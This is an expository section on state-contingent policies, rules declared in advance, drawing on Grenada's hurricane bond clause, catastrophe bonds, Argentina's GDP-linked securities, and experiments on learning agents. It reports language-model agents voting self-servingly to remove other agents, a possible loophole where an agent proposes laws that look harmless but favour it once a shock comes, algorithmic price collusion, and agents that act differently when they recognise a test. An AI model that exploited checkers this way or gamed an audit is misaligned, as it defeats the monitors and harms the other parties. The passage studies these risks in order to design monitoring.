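The American steel tariffs had been in force for 16 months before an independent body judged whether they were justified. Parties can have much of that argument before a shock if they agree on a *state-contingent policy*, a rule declared in advance that specifies what an agent will do in each state. The monitor then checks which state occurred and whether the agent did what it had declared for that state, and no longer has to decide whether the response was reasonable.

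Suppose every farm at the reservoir declares that it will take up to 150 cubic metres on days when a nearby weather station records more than 35°C, and up to 100 on other days. In the opening example, only about 4% of alarms during a heatwave were correct. If the monitor instead flags farms that take more than they declared, about 65% of alarms are correct, as in calm conditions. This assumes that it still flags 90% of defectors and only 1% of honest farms. If the rule fits badly and 5% of honest farms have to break it to save their crops, the share of correct alarms falls to 27%.

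### Grenada's hurricane clause

Grenada has used such a rule for its debts. Hurricane Ivan caused damage worth more than twice the island's annual output in 2004 (Ho and Fontana, 2021, *Sovereign Debt Evolution*). Grenada had to renegotiate its debts in 2005 and again in 2015. The second time, it obtained a clause in its international bonds that lets it postpone payments after a severe storm.

| Loss from a tropical cyclone | What Grenada may postpone |
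|---|---|
| Less than $15 million | Nothing |
| $15 million to $30 million | The next half-yearly payment |
| $30 million or more | The next two half-yearly payments |

Grenada and its creditors rely on the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), a regional pool that insures governments, to measure the loss. CCRIF does this to set its own payouts, which depend on a storm's intensity and the loss that a pre-agreed model calculates from that intensity. To postpone a payment, Grenada must have received a CCRIF payout for a loss above $15 million and must send CCRIF's written report to the bonds' trustee. Grenada still owes the postponed money, which is added to later payments, and it can use the clause only three times.

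Hurricane Beryl hit Grenada on 1 July 2024. The government received $44 million from CCRIF on 16 July, according to its Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Use of CCRIF Payout*. In August it told bondholders that the modelled loss was above $30 million and that it would skip the payments due in November and the following May. Jones (2024) reports that these two payments total just over $12.5 million and that Grenada would also postpone about $5 million on a loan from Taiwan and two smaller loans. Grenada was the first country to use a hurricane clause in a government bond.

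Other accounts give different figures. Straker (2024), in *Grenada triggers hurricane clause, deferring bondholders' payments*, quotes the notice as putting the loss above $15 million, but according to Ho and Fontana, only the higher loss threshold allows two postponements. Climate Home News' *In a world first, Grenada activates debt pause after Hurricane Beryl destruction* puts the postponed payments at about $30 million, well above Jones's total.

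Estimates of the damage differed even more. The prime minister put it at roughly a third of annual output. The *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report* (2024) by GFDRR, a disaster-risk body, put it at $218 million, or about 16.5%. The hurricane clause depended on neither estimate, whereas creditors could have spent months arguing over a clause that required "serious damage".

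Grenada also did not have to show that it was short of money. The ministry's *Debt Report 2024* records economic growth of 3.7% that year and a government surplus of 6.6% of output, helped by insurance payouts and a sharp rise in other revenue. A creditor could reasonably have asked later whether the postponement was necessary, but under the clause the answer does not affect whether Grenada kept its word.

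Parties that trust each other can also write such terms after the shock. The World Bank's *In the eye of the storm* (2024) describes staff working around the clock after Beryl to sign amendments that let governments suspend repayments, an option Saint Vincent and the Grenadines then used. But the World Bank wanted to help its borrowers, and a lender that suspected them of exaggerating would have had good reason to wait.

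### When the index and the damage disagree

Beryl also killed people in Jamaica, which had bought protection through a catastrophe bond. Investors in such a bond lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs, and the money goes to the insured country. Jones reports that Beryl did not trigger Jamaica's bond. The bond paid out its full $150 million after Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025. According to the World Bank (2025), an outside company, AIR Worldwide, determined that payout using the storm path and central pressure that the US National Hurricane Center had reported.

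*Basis risk* is the difference between what an index indicates and the loss a party suffers. Beryl damaged Jamaica without triggering a payout, which was an error if the purpose was to cover damage, but not if it was to cover only storms above a set intensity. The opposite error would be a payout after a storm that did little harm. Melissa was not such a case, because it devastated the island, but the design allows one. The World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond* (2026) describes the $200 million successor, which divides the island and surrounding waters into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. An intense storm could trigger a payout by crossing a box at sea without damaging the towns.

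At the reservoir, both errors are most likely near the threshold. Suppose the difference between the temperature at a farm and the weather station's reading has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5°C. When it is 36°C at the farm, there is about a 25% chance that the station reads below 35°C and the farm gets no extra water. At 38°C, the chance is about 2%.

The farms can limit the harm from these errors by making the allowance rise gradually, from 100 cubic metres at 33°C to 150 at 37°C. An error of one degree then changes a farm's allowance by at most 12.5 cubic metres instead of 50. A gradual rule also reduces the gain from tampering with a reading close to the threshold.

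### An index that one party calculates

Payments on Argentina's GDP-linked securities depended partly on growth figures from the government's own statistics agency, so one party to the contract calculated the index. Argentina issued the securities when it restructured its debts in 2005 and 2010, and promised extra payments in years when its economy did well enough. For 2013, one condition for payment was growth above about 3.2%.

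Early figures had suggested that the economy grew by about 4.9% in 2013. In March 2014 the agency introduced a new series, which valued output at 2004 prices instead of 1993 prices and showed growth of 3.0%. Argentina paid nothing, and investors sued. In April 2023 the High Court in London ruled that Argentina had wrongly applied the contract's adjustment for a change of base year and owed holders of the euro-denominated securities about €1.3 billion. The Court of Appeal rejected Argentina's appeal in 2024.

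The ruling depended on how to read the contract's formula, so it does not establish that Argentina changed its statistics to avoid paying. Argentina also had a good reason to change them, because the International Monetary Fund had censured it in 2013 over the quality of its data. A government that wanted to avoid the payment could have made the same change and given the same reason. The investors had agreed on an index so that they would not have to judge Argentina's conduct, but they still had to judge how Argentina calculated it.

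A hurricane clause has a similar weakness, because a government could change its insurance policy so that the same storm produced a larger modelled loss. The International Capital Market Association's *Indicative Heads of Terms for Extendible Hurricane Bonds*, a 2018 discussion draft, would have the trustee keep a certified copy of the policy in force when the bonds were issued. If the loss under the current policy exceeds the loss under the original by more than an agreed percentage, the original figure counts. The reservoir's monitor could apply the same rule after replacing a sensor or formula, by running the old one alongside the new.

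### Contracts between learning programs

In 2022 Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied binding agreements of this kind to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In *Get It in Writing*, one program proposes a contract that transfers rewards between them under specified conditions, and the others accept or refuse. If all accept, the simulation enforces the transfers.

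At the reservoir, breaking the limit gained a farm 2 in an ordinary week and 6 in a heatwave. A contract could make any farm that breaks the limit pay the others 3 in an ordinary week and 7 in a heatwave. Breaking the limit would then never be profitable, and the farms would not have to rely on later punishment to deter violations.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that self-interested programs reach the best total outcome if the range of possible contracts is wide enough and every program can fully observe the state. In their simulations, contracts also improved cooperation among programs that learned by trial and error. The observation condition is the harder one to meet here, because a contract cannot charge 7 for a breach in a heatwave unless whatever enforces it can tell that there is a heatwave and that the draw was a breach.

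### Laws that agents write for themselves

Language-model agents can write such rules themselves. Rehm tested this in the five-agent fishery described earlier. After each harvest, the agents could propose laws as short computer programs. Laws could set catch limits, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group. A checker ran each proposal on a copy of the current state and rejected impossible ones, such as laws that created resources from nothing. The agents then voted, and any law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round until the agents amended or repealed it.

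The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. An agent that the group removed does not count as having starved.

| Lake's final capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, though the gain is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They made almost no difference when the lake shrank. At a capacity of 56, the lake could feed four agents but not five, so the group had to have savings, lose a member or let someone starve.

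Across the three lakes, about 17% of the agents' proposals would have immediately removed at least one agent, whose name was shown to the voters. Only 1.6% of these proposals passed. Giving groups a starting reserve of 100 units to share raised the success rate on the smallest lake to 27.5%, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Letting the agents reason at greater length produced the same success rate, but every successful group had removed at least one member.

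On the smallest lake, early action was also associated with success. All seven groups that first removed a member in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. These numbers are small, and the groups that acted early may already have been doing better.

Agents were much more willing to approve a removal that would happen later than one that would happen at once. Rehm took a conservation law that one model had written and changed only the threshold that set off its removal clause. When the clause took effect at once and the ballot named the victim, 8.3% of votes were in favour, compared with 54.7% when it would take effect only in a later round. Most voters mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so they had not simply overlooked the clause. When voters were shown the full code, approval fell to 4.2% for the immediate removal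 and 35.4% for the later one.

A group may find it easier to agree on a painful response before a shock than during it. But the checker in Rehm's experiment tested each law only in the current state. If the condition for a removal was not yet true, the list of effects on the ballot omitted the removal. An agent that foresaw a shock could exploit this by proposing a law that looked harmless at the time of the vote but would favour that agent once the shock came. The experiment did not test whether agents would do so.

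### Testing a response before the state occurs

The checker could have tested each law in shrunken lakes as well as in the current one. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) apply this idea to pricing programs in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*. They stop two programs from learning further, then find the price each would charge after every possible pair of previous prices, including pairs that have never occurred.

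The answers form a *strategy graph*. Each pair of prices is a point, with an arrow to the pair that the programs would choose next. From any point, the arrows eventually lead to a pair of prices, or a short cycle of pairs, that repeats indefinitely. In a simple competitive market, every point leads straight to the competitive price. If the programs collude and punish undercutting, many routes pass through a low punishment price before returning to the high price.

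Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs of the kind that Calvano and colleagues used. There were 15 possible prices, so each graph had 225 points. They measured how many routes passed through the busiest point outside the final cycle, and how many points led directly into the cycle. The first measure had a correlation of +0.67 with how far profits exceeded the competitive level, and the second had a correlation of −0.67. An auditor could calculate both measures without knowing demand or the competitive price.

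These correlations can help decide which programs to examine, but they don't prove collusion. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cutoff that separates collusion from competition, and the busiest point in the graph may reflect an arbitrary response to a situation the programs rarely encountered in training. The measures also miss agreements that punish a breach by competing forever, because the high price can't be reached from most points in the graph.

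Checking a declaration is easier than detecting collusion, because the monitor already knows how the agent should respond. With five levels of temperature, five of soil moisture and four of reservoir stock, the monitor could test a farm's agent on all 100 combinations and compare each response with the declaration. The monitor would have to include these outside conditions deliberately. In Eschenbaum and Meylahn's test, the state consisted only of past prices, so the audit did not cover a change in demand.

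The number of questions grows quickly with the programs' memory. If the two pricing programs remembered two periods instead of one, the graph would have 50,625 points. Language models' answers vary, so the monitor has to repeat each question, and an agent that recognises a test may respond differently in a real heatwave. The auditor must also verify that the program it tested is the one in use, and that it hasn't learned anything since the test.

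The farms can avoid most of these problems by letting a simple program control the pumps. The agent would help write the rule, but the program would read the temperature and stop each pump at the declared limit. The monitor would then need to test only that program and its sensors, which is much easier than predicting a language model's behaviour.

### Readings, gaps and amendments

A declaration is only as reliable as the readings that determine the state. In Rehm's simulation, laws could read the fish stock, but any attempt to overwrite it caused an error. This stops an agent from falsifying the reading, but not from overfishing to set off a law that relaxes catch limits when stocks are low. As with Germany's exception for emergencies, the trigger should be outside the parties' control. Grenada's trigger is a storm, and the farms' trigger should be the temperature rather than the reservoir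 level. The monitor could use the median reading from three weather stations, so that tampering with one station could not move the result outside the range of the other two readings.

No declaration covers every situation. Grenada's clause applies only to tropical cyclones, so its payments would still be due after an earthquake. Barbados added earthquakes and extreme rainfall when it adopted its own version in 2018. The parties still need a rule for unlisted situations, including sensor failure. If that rule left each farm to use its own judgement, an agent could gain freedom by disabling a sensor. It is safer to keep the ordinary limit of 100 by default and let a farm prove that it needs more, as under the escape clauses in the previous section.

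The parties also need to restrict changes to the declaration. Rehm's agents could propose an amendment in any round, which would let an agent with a good forecast tailor the rule to a shock that only it could see coming. A notice period helps if it is longer than the agent can forecast. If an agent can predict heatwaves ten days ahead, that forecast gives it no advantage when changes take effect after 14 days. The parties could still allow immediate changes by unanimous consent to respond to something nobody had expected.

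### Declarations that favour whoever writes them

A self-serving agent will presumably declare a self-serving policy. For example, a farm could propose taking 150 cubic metres of water on every day above 28°C, knowing that its crop needs the water only above 35°C, and then follow that policy exactly.

But the other farms can refuse the proposal, and they can work out in advance how much water they would lose under it. Suppose weather records show that summers average 60 days above 28°C and 10 above 35°C. The proposal would give the farm up to 3,000 extra cubic metres of water a summer, compared with 500 under the higher threshold. During a heatwave, the others would have to judge the farm's excuse with much less information and no time to bargain.

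Grenada's creditors bargained in this way. Straker reports that the clauses in Grenada's three agreements differed markedly, and that private bondholders offered a less flexible version than Taiwan's export-import bank did. Some of Barbados's bondholders worried that the government might use its clause opportunistically. They obtained the right to block a postponement within 15 days if holders of half the debt agreed. But the veto reduces the advantage of declaring a rule in advance, because bondholders can reopen the question of whether the government's claim is reasonable after a storm.

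Uncertainty about the future can also restrain self-interest. In Rehm's simulation, the model Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own removal laws 85% of the time when the ballot showed that they would remove another agent, and 3% of the time when they would remove Qwen itself. In the controlled test, agents were about 11 percentage points less likely to approve an immediate removal if they were the victim. For future removals, this difference disappeared when the ballot named nobody, but was 37 points when it named the victim.

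An agent that can predict whom a rule will hurt loses this reason to be fair, even if the ballot contains no names. The best time to agree on a rule is therefore well before any agent can make a useful forecast, which for a rule about heatwaves might be in winter.

Even then, a farm knows some lasting facts about itself that the others don't. A farm on wet soil would gladly accept a rule based on temperature, because it could take 150 cubic metres on every hot day without needing that much. The declaration would allow this, but it would also limit the excess to 50 cubic metres a day on about ten days a summer, which the other farms could take into account before agreeing.
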